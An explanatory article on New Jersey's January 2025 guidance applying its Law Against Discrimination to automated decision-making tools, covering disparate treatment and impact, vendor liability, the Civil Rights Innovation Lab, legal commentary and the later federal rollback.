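# New Jersey's January 2025 guidance on algorithmic discrimination

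## New Jersey's anti-discrimination law and automated decisions before 2025

On 9 January 2025 New Jersey's Attorney General, Matthew Platkin, and the state's Division on Civil Rights published *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination*, a 13-page document. They use "algorithmic discrimination" to mean discrimination that results from the use of automated decision-making tools. The guidance's central claim is that the Law Against Discrimination, the state's main civil rights statute, applies when an employer, landlord or lender uses software to make a decision, just as it applies when people decide alone. According to the guidance, a business can break this law even if it does not mean to discriminate, and even if another company built the tool.

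The Division presented all this as a reading of law already on the books, some of it eighty years old.

### The Law Against Discrimination

The Law Against Discrimination (LAD) took effect on 16 April 1945, almost twenty years before Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The first version was narrower than today's. The Legislature did not expressly ban sex discrimination, for example, until 1970. In *Peper v. Princeton University Board of Trustees* (1978), the New Jersey Supreme Court counted more than a dozen amendments and described them as a gradual response to forms of discrimination that the earlier text did not cover.

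The act now covers employment, housing, public accommodations (roughly, places open to the public), credit and contracting. The text in the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2024) defines its terms broadly. An "employer" is any person or organisation, including the state and its agencies, with no minimum number of workers. Public accommodations include taverns, boardwalks, hospitals, public libraries and universities. The act also applies to unions, employment agencies and real estate brokers. Distinctly private clubs and religious schools are exempt from the rules on public accommodations, and the act generally does not apply when an owner who lives in one half of a two-family house rents out the other half. The Division calls anyone who must comply a "covered entity". A separate clause forbids any person, whether an employer or not, to aid or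 abet a violation.

The act forbids discrimination because of a protected characteristic, such as race, creed, national origin, sex, pregnancy, sexual orientation, gender identity or disability. Since December 2019, "race" has included hair texture and hairstyles such as braids and locks.

The list changes from field to field, which is easy to miss. Age and genetic information count in employment but not in housing or public accommodations. Housing law, for its part, protects a tenant's source of lawful income, which stops a landlord from refusing people who pay with a government voucher, and the employment list has no equivalent. So an employer who turns away a 60-year-old because of her age breaks the LAD, while a landlord who does the same does not. (The act opens with a declaration of rights that names age for housing as well, but only the practices listed in a later section count as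 unlawful discrimination.)

A person who believes a covered entity has discriminated against them can file a complaint with the Division or sue in the Superior Court, the state's main trial court. Even without a complaint, the Attorney General or the Division's director can open an investigation, subpoena documents and testimony, and bring a case before an administrative judge or in the Superior Court. Victims can recover compensatory and punitive damages. The Division, part of the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, also enforces the state's family leave law and its limits on asking housing applicants about criminal records.

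### Treatment and impact

Lawyers divide discrimination into two kinds, and most of the argument about automated decisions depends on the difference.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. In an ordinary case, a restaurant owner throws away every application from a woman because he wants men in his kitchen. It is hard for a rejected applicant to prove the owner's motive, though a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment.

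A practice that looks neutral has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no one intended to discriminate. For example, a company might require a driver's licence for a job that involves no driving. The rule applies to everyone, but it excludes people with disabilities and immigrants more often than others because many of them have no licence. The Division used a licence requirement as one of its examples in its proposed *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2024).

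The uneven effect alone does not make the practice unlawful. A covered entity may keep the practice if it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest and there is no less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same interest with less harm to the group. A delivery firm could easily justify requiring its drivers to have a licence, but the company with the desk job would struggle to justify the same requirement. This is the more important of the two theories for software, because an employer who buys a hiring tool may not know about or intend the pattern in its results.

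New Jersey's courts took both theories from federal employment law, decades before artificial intelligence became a concern. The usual starting point is *Peper*. Ilene Peper worked in Princeton University's personnel office and sued for sex discrimination after the university promoted two of her male colleagues in 1973 and passed her over. She lost. The LAD did not yet cover private universities as employers, so the New Jersey Supreme Court heard her claim under the state constitution, and only disparate treatment was in dispute. But the court wanted a general standard for discrimination claims under state law, so it set out the federal definitions of both theories, reasoning that some uniformity was in everyone's interest where the federal standards were "useful and fair".

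The New Jersey Supreme Court applied this principle the same year in *Countiss v. Trenton State College* (1978), a case that had come up through the Division. Citing *Peper*, the court classed the college's conduct as sex discrimination because of its impact, "regardless of absence of invidious intent", but refused to uphold the Division's order that the college take Countiss back with tenure.

The sentence the Division quotes most readily, "The LAD is not a fault- or intent-based statute," comes from *Lehmann v. Toys 'R' Us* (1993), where an employee complained of sexual comments and touching at work. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that she did not have to prove that her employer meant to discriminate. It reasoned that unintentional discrimination might be less blameworthy but is not necessarily less harmful, and that the act is aimed at effects. The court repeated the sentence in 2023,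 in a case about a child whom an adult had touched sexually over five months. A lower court had thought the man's motive was paedophilia, not hostility to her sex, but the Supreme Court treated the touching as inherently "because of" sex.

*Lehmann* is a harassment case, and the employee still had to show that the harassment would not have happened but for her sex. It did not concern a neutral rule with an uneven effect. Applying it to a hiring program that nobody designed to discriminate therefore extends the case. The Division on Civil Rights does this in the guidance, citing the passage as authority that a covered entity can violate the act without intending to discriminate.

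*Gerety v. Atlantic City Hilton Casino Resort* (2005) is the better authority for disparate impact as such. Gerety, a casino employee pregnant with twins, went on medical leave in October 1997. The casino allowed every employee 26 weeks of leave in a year, more than twice what state or federal law required, and made no exceptions. It dismissed her the day after her allowance ran out in April 1998, about two weeks before she gave birth. The justices acknowledged that both disparate treatment and disparate impact are "cognizable under the LAD", meaning that a court will hear a claim based on either. They ruled for the casino on the main point, holding by four votes to three that an even-handed leave policy more generous than the law required was not in itself sex discrimination, and sent the case back to the trial court. Chief Justice Poritz, writing for the dissenters, thought the policy's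 impact on women made it discriminatory.

*Gerety* therefore settled that the theory exists, but it also showed how hard a claim can be to win. The seven judges split almost evenly on whether applying a fixed rule to a pregnant woman placed the kind of burden on women that the act forbids. A fixed cut-off in software could produce the same disagreement.

Disparate impact claims had also arisen in housing. An appellate court analysed one in 2004, in a dispute over tax credits for low-income housing, and the Division on Civil Rights analysed another in 2019, in a complaint against a property management company. The decisions that the Division cited in 2024 to show that the theory was established came from employment and housing, so it was better established in those areas than in others, such as a shop's dealings with its customers.

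### What a guidance document can do

The Legislature enacted the LAD as a statute, and it binds everyone it covers. A regulation is also binding, but an agency writes it under power granted by the Legislature. The LAD lets the Attorney General adopt "suitable rules and regulations" to carry out the act, and the Division must publish a proposed rule and take public comments before the rule becomes final. An agency can issue guidance without these steps, but guidance only explains how the agency understands the law and binds nobody outside the agency.

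In the first footnote of the January 2025 guidance, the Division on Civil Rights stated that the guidance adds no requirements to the LAD and creates no rights or obligations, and that the Division would not enforce it as a substitute for the act. A tenant who believes that a screening program rejected her because of her race would therefore sue under the LAD and have to prove a violation of it. The landlord could argue that the Division had misread the statute.

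The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights wrote the guidance and also investigates complaints, so a business that ignores its reading of the Law Against Discrimination (LAD) is taking a risk whatever the document's formal status. In *Peper*, the New Jersey Supreme Court said that it places "great weight" on an agency's interpretation of the statute it enforces, and that an Attorney General's opinion also carries weight where the agency has relied on it. The opinion in that case was that the LAD did not cover private universities, which counted against Ilene Peper, and the Division had acted on it by closing another person's complaint. It is less certain whether judges would give the same weight to general guidance that disclaims any legal force of its own.

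### How the guidance came about

On 3 June 2024, the Division on Civil Rights proposed binding rules on disparate impact in all the fields that the Law Against Discrimination covers. The proposal included automated hiring tools among the practices that might have such an impact. Its definition of these tools covered any program or procedure meant to make employment decisions in a person's place or to help a person make them, from the choice of who sees a job advertisement to decisions about pay. The Division maintained that the rules would largely write down what state and federal courts had already decided, and would create no new liability.

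The public had until 2 August to comment. On 18 November 2024 the Division responded by proposing two substantial changes, which it later described in the adoption notice for the final *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025). In the June version, a less discriminatory alternative had to be "equally effective". The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey and the state bar association objected to this phrase, and the Division proposed deleting it. It also proposed widening the definition of a complainant to include people who go to court or arbitration instead of to the Division.

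Those changes led to a second comment period, which ran until 17 January 2025. The guidance came out eight days before comments closed, while the rules were still a draft. It cites the draft in its footnotes to support its account of disparate impact, and its wording of the test already omits "equally effective". Because proposed rules are not binding, the guidance's legal authority when it appeared came from the statute and the court decisions.

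One recommendation of New Jersey's Artificial Intelligence Task Force was that the Division issue guidance to educate the public about bias and discrimination in the use of AI, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance* (2025). Governor Phil Murphy had created the task force by executive order in October 2023 (Government Technology, *N.J. AI Task Force Report Addresses Workforce, Innovation*). Its co-chairs were Beth Noveck, the state's chief AI strategist; Christopher Rein, the head of its technology office; and Tim Sullivan, the head of its economic development authority (New Jersey AI Task Force, *NJ AI Task Force Report*). The governor's office released the task force's report on 12 November 2024 (*Murphy Administration Releases Report from Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, 2024), and the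 Division issued its guidance within two months.

Between 2022 and 2024, four federal agencies issued documents applying existing law on hiring, housing or credit to automated tools: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department. In the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection*, dated 4 April 2024, those four and several other agencies declared that their legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". The Division wrote nearly the same thing about the LAD nine months later.

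## What the January 2025 guidance says

In the first half of the guidance, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights mostly explains what automated decision-making tools are and how they can produce biased results, with examples from hospitals, drugstores, policing and hiring. In the second half, it applies the state's Law Against Discrimination (LAD) to these tools.

### What counts as a tool, and who uses one

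The Division defines an automated decision-making tool as any technological tool that people use "to automate all or part of the human decision-making process". Its examples range from generative AI to simple decision trees, which are fixed series of questions. A tool can qualify even if a person makes the final decision, so software that sorts résumés for a manager to read would count.

This wide definition of a "tool" has few consequences because, as the Division explains in a footnote, a tool raises an issue under the LAD only when its use results in unlawful discrimination. A landlord who turns away everyone with a housing voucher breaks the law whether he uses software or makes the decisions himself. The definition would have large consequences in a law that made companies audit every tool.

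To show how common the tools are, the Division cites a Rutgers University survey, *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, by Liu, Eaton and colleagues. The survey collected answers from 233 organisations between March and June 2023, and 63% of them used at least one AI-enabled hiring tool. Among the organisations that used a tool, 47% agreed that such tools might lead to unfair outcomes, 21% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The Division instead gives the 47% figure as a share of all the employers surveyed.

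The 63% is at best a rough guide to New Jersey employers as a whole, because nearly half of the organisations had more than 500 employees and at least some of them volunteered after an open invitation from the New Jersey Business & Industry Association (NJBIA). Even among the organisations with at least one tool, 60% never used AI to analyse or evaluate applications and 46% never used it to score or rank candidates.

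### How bias gets into a tool

The Division traces most discriminatory results to the way people design, train or deploy a tool.

Design covers the developer's choices about what the tool predicts and what information it uses. The best-documented case in the guidance is a program that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The program did not use race. Its developer wanted to identify people with complex health needs but built it to predict medical costs, assuming that sicker people cost more.

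Sicker patients cost more on average, but in the records of about 50,000 patients at one large hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The Black patients had received less care, for reasons that may include poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically selected people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

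Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the hospital selected automatically. The researchers estimated that an unbiased program would have raised that share to 46.5%, using a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the gap in health closed. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

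Two other findings from the study matter for complying with the LAD. The program predicted costs about equally well for both races, so a hospital that checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Doctors considered patients with somewhat lower scores and could enrol them, but Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that the doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

In another example about design, the Division reports that a tool for choosing whom the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) should audit picked fewer lower-income and Black people once it predicted the amount of unpaid tax instead of the likelihood of a misreport. The Division presents this as a redesign of the IRS's tool, but *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Emily Black, 2022), one of the two studies behind the example, was research on tax and audit records from 2010 to 2014. The Division's example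 of deliberate bias is iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that settled a federal agency's allegation that its hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

During training, a tool learns patterns from data that may contain errors, leave some groups out or record past discrimination. The Division also describes a 2024 test in which Bloomberg gave OpenAI's GPT equally qualified applicants with different names. GPT ranked Asian women first for a financial analyst job more than twice as often as Black men. This was a news organisation's experiment, although the Division describes it as a finding about employers' use of the tool.

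The main example for training is the drugstore chain Rite Aid. According to a December 2023 Federal Trade Commission complaint, Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The system compared customers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and alerted employees by phone of any match. Many of the stored pictures were blurry or badly lit. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Employees followed customers, ordered them to leave or called the police. After one false match, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

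The FTC alleged that the errors disproportionately affected Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. Part of its evidence was that about 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The agency also found that alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were more likely to have low confidence scores, which made them more likely to be wrong. Rite Aid had not tested whether accuracy varied by race or sex.

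The agency announced in *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) that Rite Aid had settled and agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. No court has therefore tested the allegations in the complaint. The case is also an awkward example of training, because the poor pictures were in the list of suspects against which the system compared customers, not in the data used to teach it to recognise faces. The remedy would differ too, since a shop can delete a blurry photograph but usually cannot retrain its vendor's software.

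Deployment can introduce bias into a tool that seemed unbiased in testing. A company might use the tool for a purpose its designers did not intend, or only on some groups of people. It might also feed the tool's results back into it as new data, creating a feedback loop. The Division bases this last point on research into PredPol, a discontinued program that police used to predict where crime would occur.

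In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Health surveys suggested that people of different races used drugs at roughly the same rate, but the police had made most of their drug arrests in a few largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods. The algorithm kept selecting those neighbourhoods, so Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. Day after day, the algorithm predicted a higher likelihood of crime in the places it had already selected.

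All this happened in a simulation, and the 20% was an assumption. The company also objected that it did not predict drug crimes at all, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, as it told Mic for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop does not depend on accurate estimates of drug use. If police find more crime where the algorithm sends them, it will keep sending them there. That is a good answer, but the effect is probably weaker for crimes such as car theft, which victims usually report themselves. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, obtained PredPol in 2018, though they said they never used its predictions to direct patrols.

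The Division does not argue that businesses should avoid automation. It describes a Stanford tool that searches property records for racially restrictive language faster and more accurately than people can, so that officials can remove it. It also cites University of Bath research, which found that a lender could change a tool for setting sales commissions on car loans so that it stopped discriminating by gender and still increased profits. A third example, that software can help people with low credit scores by considering other evidence, comes from a joint letter by consumer groups and financial technology companies, and some of those companies presumably sell such software.

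### Three routes to liability

The Division does not call any of these cases a violation of the LAD in itself. In its first footnote, which also disclaims any new duties, it says that discrimination claims depend heavily on their facts and that it is not prejudging any scenario or use of a tool. The same caution applies to the hypothetical examples in the second half of the guidance, which show three ways a covered entity could break the law.

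The guidance describes disparate treatment as one form of algorithmic discrimination, which can occur through a tool's design or its use. A landlord engages in disparate treatment if his software excludes tenants who pay with housing vouchers, or if he runs a screening program only on Black applicants. In the second case, the discrimination lies in the choice of whom to screen, even if the program itself is fair.

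The Division illustrates a proxy with the example of a landlord who wants to rent only to immigrants because he thinks they are less likely to complain about defects in the property. His screening tool selects applicants who provide an individual taxpayer identification number instead of a Social Security number. Only some immigrants can get such a number, so the landlord is in effect choosing tenants by national origin, even though the tool does not use national origin as a criterion.

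The Division requires a proxy to be close but does not say how close. Its example is an easy case, in which a landlord with a bad motive uses a nearly perfect proxy. A machine-learning tool might find a much looser proxy by itself, such as a ZIP code or a gap in someone's work history, without anyone noticing. It is unclear whether a court would call that disparate treatment or disparate impact. The answer could decide a case, because a covered entity can justify a disparate impact, but the Division mentions no similar justification for disparate treatment.

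Disparate impact discrimination can occur without a discriminatory motive or a proxy for a protected characteristic. The Division gives the example of a company whose software for assessing contract bids disproportionately screens out bids from women-owned businesses. In another example, a shop uses facial recognition to keep out former shoplifters, and the system wrongly flags customers in religious headwear more often than others. Preventing theft is surely a legitimate interest, so the dispute would probably be about whether the shop needs this system and whether it could prevent theft with less harm. It could, for instance, have an employee check a customer's identity before asking them to leave.

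On that last question, the Division considers whether the covered entity tested its tool for bias or looked at alternatives. It quotes its own draft rules, under which an employer's use of a hiring tool "may have a disparate impact" if the employer has not adequately tested the tool and shown that it does not harm a protected group. The Division applies the same idea to landlords, shops and lenders. But it treats testing only as evidence, so failing to test would not be a violation on its own.

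The last route concerns reasonable accommodations, the changes that a covered entity must make for people because of disability, religion, pregnancy or breastfeeding. The duty applies if the entity knew or should have known of the need, unless the changes would cause undue hardship. Software can interfere with accommodations. For example, an employer might test applicants' typing speed with a program that cannot measure typing on a non-traditional keyboard. An applicant who uses one because of a disability would then get a score that does not reflect how fast she types.

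A tool can also fail to account for an accommodation the employer has already made. In another of the Division's examples, an employer monitors productivity with software that flags unusual breaks. The software repeatedly flags an employee who has permission for extra breaks to express breast milk, and the employer may violate the LAD if it accepts the software's recommendation to discipline her. Similarly, a hiring tool whose training data included nobody who worked with an accommodation may reject applicants who could do the job with one. The Division treats this as a possible disparate impact as well.

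### Tools from another company

Many covered entities buy their tools. Liu and colleagues most often found hiring products from companies such as LinkedIn, Workday and ADP, and an employer who uses these products may not understand how they work. The Division maintains that neither buying a tool nor failing to understand it is a defence.

The LAD governs what employers, landlords and other covered entities do, and rejecting an applicant is still the employer's act even when a program recommended it. Otherwise a company could avoid the law by paying somebody else to make its selections. Since a violation does not require intent, an employer who did not know a program was biased is in much the same position as one who accidentally wrote a biased rule.

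The Rite Aid case shows how the risk can fall on the buyer, although the FTC brought it under a different law. According to the FTC's complaint, one of Rite Aid's two vendors had refused in its contract to accept any responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid did not ask that vendor whether anyone had tested the system for accuracy. The FTC sued Rite Aid, and one of the charges was this failure to ask.

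The Division's legal support for this position is weaker than its reasoning. It cites no New Jersey court decision about a purchased tool. It cites a section of its own proposed rules for the general statement that covered entities are liable for practices that result in discrimination. For the point about vendors, it cites documents in which two federal agencies interpreted federal employment and credit law. In one, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they could not excuse a violation by saying their technology was too complicated to understand. A New Jersey judge might well find this persuasive, but a federal agency's reading of federal law does not bind the state's courts on the meaning of the LAD.

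The Division calls it "critical" that developers, vendors and the businesses that use their tools evaluate the tools' design and testing before use and keep checking the tools afterwards. But it addresses liability only for covered entities, and does not discuss whether a software company could be liable under the LAD's clause against aiding and abetting.

### The suggested precautions

The most practical part of the guidance is in its last footnote, where the Division lists steps that covered entities can take to find and reduce bias:

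- checking the quality of the data used to design, train and run a tool
- assessing the tool's likely impact
- having independent parties audit it for bias, both before and after deployment
- telling people that the tool is in use
- involving the people it affects in its development
- "red-teaming" it, which means deliberately attacking the tool to look for flaws

The Division does not require any of these steps, and it describes the list as incomplete. It also does not promise that a business that follows them all will be safe from a claim. It warns that no single solution fits every tool, because the right one depends on the source of the bias. For example, more patient records would not have fixed the hospital program, because its main fault was in what it predicted.

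In the Rutgers survey, Liu and colleagues found that 14% of organisations that used AI-enabled hiring tools had arranged an independent bias audit, probably the most expensive step for employers. Another 49% had not arranged one, and 37% did not know.

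## The Civil Rights Innovation Lab and the first responses in 2025

The guidance was part of a larger programme, the Civil Rights and Technology Initiative, which the Division launched the same day. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, the Initiative was meant to address discrimination and bias-based harassment arising from AI and other advanced technologies, and to support innovation by explaining how the LAD applies to them.

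The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights describes two parts of its technology work on its web page *Civil Rights and Technology*. The Algorithmic Fairness Project covers how employers, landlords, shops, lenders and contractors might break the law with the tools they use, and how they can reduce that risk. The guidance falls under this project. The Civil Rights Innovation Lab covers technology that the Division itself might use.

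### The Lab's purpose and first steps

The Lab's announced purpose is to find or develop technology for the Division's own enforcement, outreach and public education. The Division mentioned faster handling of complaints, help with investigations, better accessibility and changes to its internal policies. It described no way for a company to submit a product for testing or certification, so a landlord who wants his screening software checked for bias would have to find an auditor elsewhere.

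The Division planned to work with outside experts on a "blueprint" for AI tools suited to its process for individual complaints, and to write protocols for using such tools responsibly. It would need the protocols because a program for sorting complaints could discriminate in the ways the guidance describes. For instance, if investigators had tended to close cases brought by people who write little English, a program trained on those cases might give similar complaints a low priority.

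The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Request for Information* (2024) gives the most detailed account of a tool the Lab might adopt, though it predates the Lab. The January announcement said the request was issued "earlier this year", but it is dated 25 July 2024. It asked how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could search job and housing websites for posts that break the state's civil rights laws. These sites usually forbid such posts, but the Division wrote that blatant examples were easy to find. A listing that refuses tenants with housing vouchers would be one example. The software would collect suspect posts, and investigators would decide whether to act.

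Most of the questions were practical. The Division asked whether ready-made products existed, how it would train a model to recognise an unlawful post, and how the tool would cope with websites that block automated visitors. It also asked whether search engine companies such as Google would cooperate, and how to reduce the work that lawful posts flagged by mistake would create for its staff. The Division did not ask about bias in the tool itself, although it later urged businesses to test their own tools for bias. Answers were due by 23 August, and the Division warned that it would not award a contract based on them.

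Even a very good tool of this kind would catch only discrimination that appears in the words of a post. It would not detect that a website shows a job advertisement mostly to men, or that a program ranks applicants unfairly.

The other early steps were educational. The Division scheduled an online panel discussion for 16 January 2025 to launch the Lab and promised free public training on bias in automated tools later in the year. Its web page listed a two-hour session on 3 February about the LAD's protections and ways to reduce bias.

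Sundeep Iyer, the director who signed the guidance, left the post two months after the launch. In the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Platkin Announces Leadership Changes* (2025), Platkin named Yolanda Melville, his senior counsel and director of community engagement, to succeed Iyer from 19 March. Iyer moved to a senior job in Platkin's office. The announcement listed the Lab among Iyer's achievements and called it the first in the country. It also credited him with completing nearly 80% more investigations a year in 2023 and 2024 than the Division completed in Governor Murphy's first two years, but that increase came from reorganising the process before the Lab existed.

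Under Melville, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights still listed innovation as one of four priorities on its home page in May 2025. By April, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General had filed only two press releases under the Lab's name, the launch announcement and the notice about the new director. There appears to be no later public record of a tool, protocol or blueprint from the Lab. The Lab may still have produced some, since the Division could use a complaint-sorting program internally without announcing it.

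### Reactions to the guidance

The warmest praise for the Initiative came from state officials Murphy, Platkin, Iyer and Beth Noveck, in the press release that announced it. Noveck had co-chaired the task force that recommended the guidance, so she was not a neutral judge. Murphy said that the state was "using artificial intelligence to help detect discrimination", but according to the rest of the release, the Division was still exploring partnerships and asking what tools existed.

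Reporters mostly treated the guidance as a clarification of existing law. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Says Its Anti-Bias Law Extends to AI Decision-Making* (2025) appeared the same evening and placed New Jersey among other states trying to address discrimination in automated technology. Konnath (2025) covered the guidance the next day in *NJ Says Existing Anti-Discrimination Law Applies To Using AI* for the legal news service Law360, and WRNJ Radio, a local station, carried the state's press release. *New Jersey AG Platkin Announces New Guidance on AI Use* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Regulatory Oversight, described the announcement as one of many recent cases of attorneys general leading AI regulation.

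Employment lawyers wrote the most detailed responses. Their firms advise employers, so they focused on how a business could avoid a claim and said little about whether the guidance would help a rejected applicant win a claim.

The firm Jackson Lewis, writing in National Law Review's *New Jersey Attorney General* (2025), counted the guidance among nationwide efforts "to regulate, or at least clarify the application of existing law". It noted that the Division had added no requirements, and advised organisations to question a tool's developers before using it and to test it regularly. Ogletree, another employer-side firm, agreed in National Law Review's *New Jersey Division on Civil Rights Issues New Guidance on 'Algorithmic Discrimination'* (2025) that there were no new obligations, but thought the Division might now examine employers' tools more closely. It suggested a bias audit and a review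 of vendor contracts, and mentioned a bill then before the Legislature that would have required companies that sell hiring tools to audit them for bias every year.

*AI in the Garden State*, written for the firm Littler, focuses mostly on tools that employers get from vendors. Kelley and McCarron wrote that the guidance "leaves no room for ambiguity" about an employer's liability for these tools. They advised employers to ask vendors how a tool was designed and trained, teach staff to use it properly, audit its results and tell applicants about it, even though the Division does not require notice.

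Kelley and McCarron also reversed the Division's example of the landlord who prefers applicants with taxpayer numbers, suggesting that an employer whose tool prefers Social Security numbers might face a claim too. They called this consistent with the guidance, but it is a harder case because an employer could have ordinary payroll or tax reasons for wanting the number.

K&L Gates' *New Jersey's Attorney General and Division on Civil Rights Starts 2025* (2025), dated 1 May, contained the longest list of advice. The firm thought the Division took "a broad view" of who could be liable. It recommended that a committee with members from departments such as human resources and IT oversee AI tools, and that only trained employees be allowed to use them. It said contracts should require vendors to explain their algorithms and to compensate the employer if a tool breaks the law, backed by insurance.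 It also suggested an annual outside audit, with the employer and vendor sharing the cost.

Under such a contract, a rejected applicant would still sue the employer, which would then try to recover the money from the vendor. A large company can probably negotiate these terms, but a landlord who has six flats and subscribes to the software probably can't. One of Rite Aid's vendors had made the drugstore chain accept the opposite arrangement.

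None of these four firms disputed the Division's reading of the LAD, but they may not all agree with it. Lawyers writing for clients tend to recommend caution, and the same lawyers could argue for a narrower reading when defending an employer in court.

NCJAR, a New Jersey realtors' association, sums up the guidance as "No new law, but clear expectations" on an undated web page, *Data & Statistics*. It tells members to review the software they use to manage customer records, rank sales leads, market homes and screen tenants. No civil rights group appears to have published a response to the guidance itself, though the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of New Jersey had commented on the draft rules.

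### The reversal in Washington

Eleven days after the guidance came out, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had directed federal agencies to address discrimination among other risks. On 23 January he told agencies to review what they had done under that order. The Labor Department took down its advice on best practices the same week. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed its AI documents on 27 January, Cullen (2025) reported the next day in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*.

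The Division had cited several of these documents less than three weeks earlier. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists what the EEOC and the Labor Department removed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later replaced a memorandum on the government's own use of AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also later withdrew guidance, in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* and HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026).

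| Federal document | What the Division cites it for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC, May 2022, on AI and disability at work | Accommodations; tools from vendors | EEOC removed it on 27 January 2025 |
| EEOC, May 2023, on AI and federal employment discrimination law | How employers use tools; tools from vendors | EEOC removed it on 27 January 2025 |
| Labor Department, October 2024, on best practices | Suggested precautions | The department removed it in late January 2025 |
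| OMB, March 2024, on federal agencies' use of AI | Suggested precautions | OMB replaced it in April 2025 |
| CFPB, May 2022, on credit decisions by complex algorithms | Tools that the user does not understand | CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025 |
| HUD, April 2024, on digital advertising | How tools affect housing; suggested precautions | HUD withdrew it on 17 September 2025 |

Some of the federal support remained. HUD's list does not include its guidance on tenant screening, which the Division also cites. The new OMB memorandum gives agencies advice similar to the old one's, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

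The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights lost the most federal support for its position on tools from another company. That position had relied on the two EEOC documents and the CFPB circular, and all three were gone by the middle of May. Their removal does not change the merits of their reasoning, and a New Jersey judge can still read them. But they no longer represent the federal agencies' views, and an employer's lawyer would be sure to mention that.

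The federal statutes did not change. Joseph Lockinger, a lawyer at Cooley who represents employers, told Cullen that the agencies had never tried to create new law and had "largely just" explained that existing law applies to AI tools. Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* made the same point about state laws. Other lawyers thought the documents had mattered in practice. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that companies rely on informal guidance where courts have not yet ruled, and that the reversal might worry businesses as much as civil rights advocates. Olga Akselrod of the ACLU expected more uncertainty for employers and more harm to workers.

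Trump went further on 23 April, when he signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawn documents had explained how the law applies to software, but this order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability itself "to the maximum degree possible". Agencies had to give low priority to enforcing the laws that impose it, and the main civil rights and lending agencies had 45 days to review their pending cases.

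According to the order, disparate impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when groups have different results, and so pushes businesses to take race into account to avoid lawsuits. The first claim does not describe the LAD well, since a New Jersey business can keep a practice that has an uneven effect if it can justify the practice.

The second claim is stronger. An employer who evened out a hiring tool's results by adding points for applicants of one race would be treating people differently because of race, which the LAD also forbids. But a business can often reduce a disparity without doing that, as the researchers did when they redesigned the hospital program.

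The order did not change the LAD, because a president can direct federal agencies but cannot amend a state statute. Federal law sometimes overrides state law (preemption), and Trump told the US Attorney General to determine whether it overrides state laws on disparate impact or whether those laws violate the Constitution. Until a court accepted either argument against the LAD, or Congress passed a law that displaced it, the Division and New Jersey's courts could continue to apply it as before.

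If a hiring tool rejected a New Jersey worker and she suspected a disparate impact, she could still sue under federal law. The EEOC was now less likely to take up her case, but the Division could still investigate under the LAD. Melville had already argued in March that "an uncertain time for civil rights protections in America" made the work of states more important.

Over time, New Jersey judges may have fewer federal rulings on automated tools to draw on. They have borrowed from federal discrimination law since *Peper* in 1978, and if federal agencies bring fewer disparate impact cases, federal judges will probably decide fewer questions about these tools.

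## The binding rules of December 2025 and the events of 2026

The guidance was not binding, and federal agencies later withdrew much of the material it cited. Covered entities do, however, have to follow the disparate impact rules that Yolanda Melville, director of the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, adopted on 5 November 2025. The rules took effect on 15 December 2025 and expire in December 2032, according to the Division's adoption notice.

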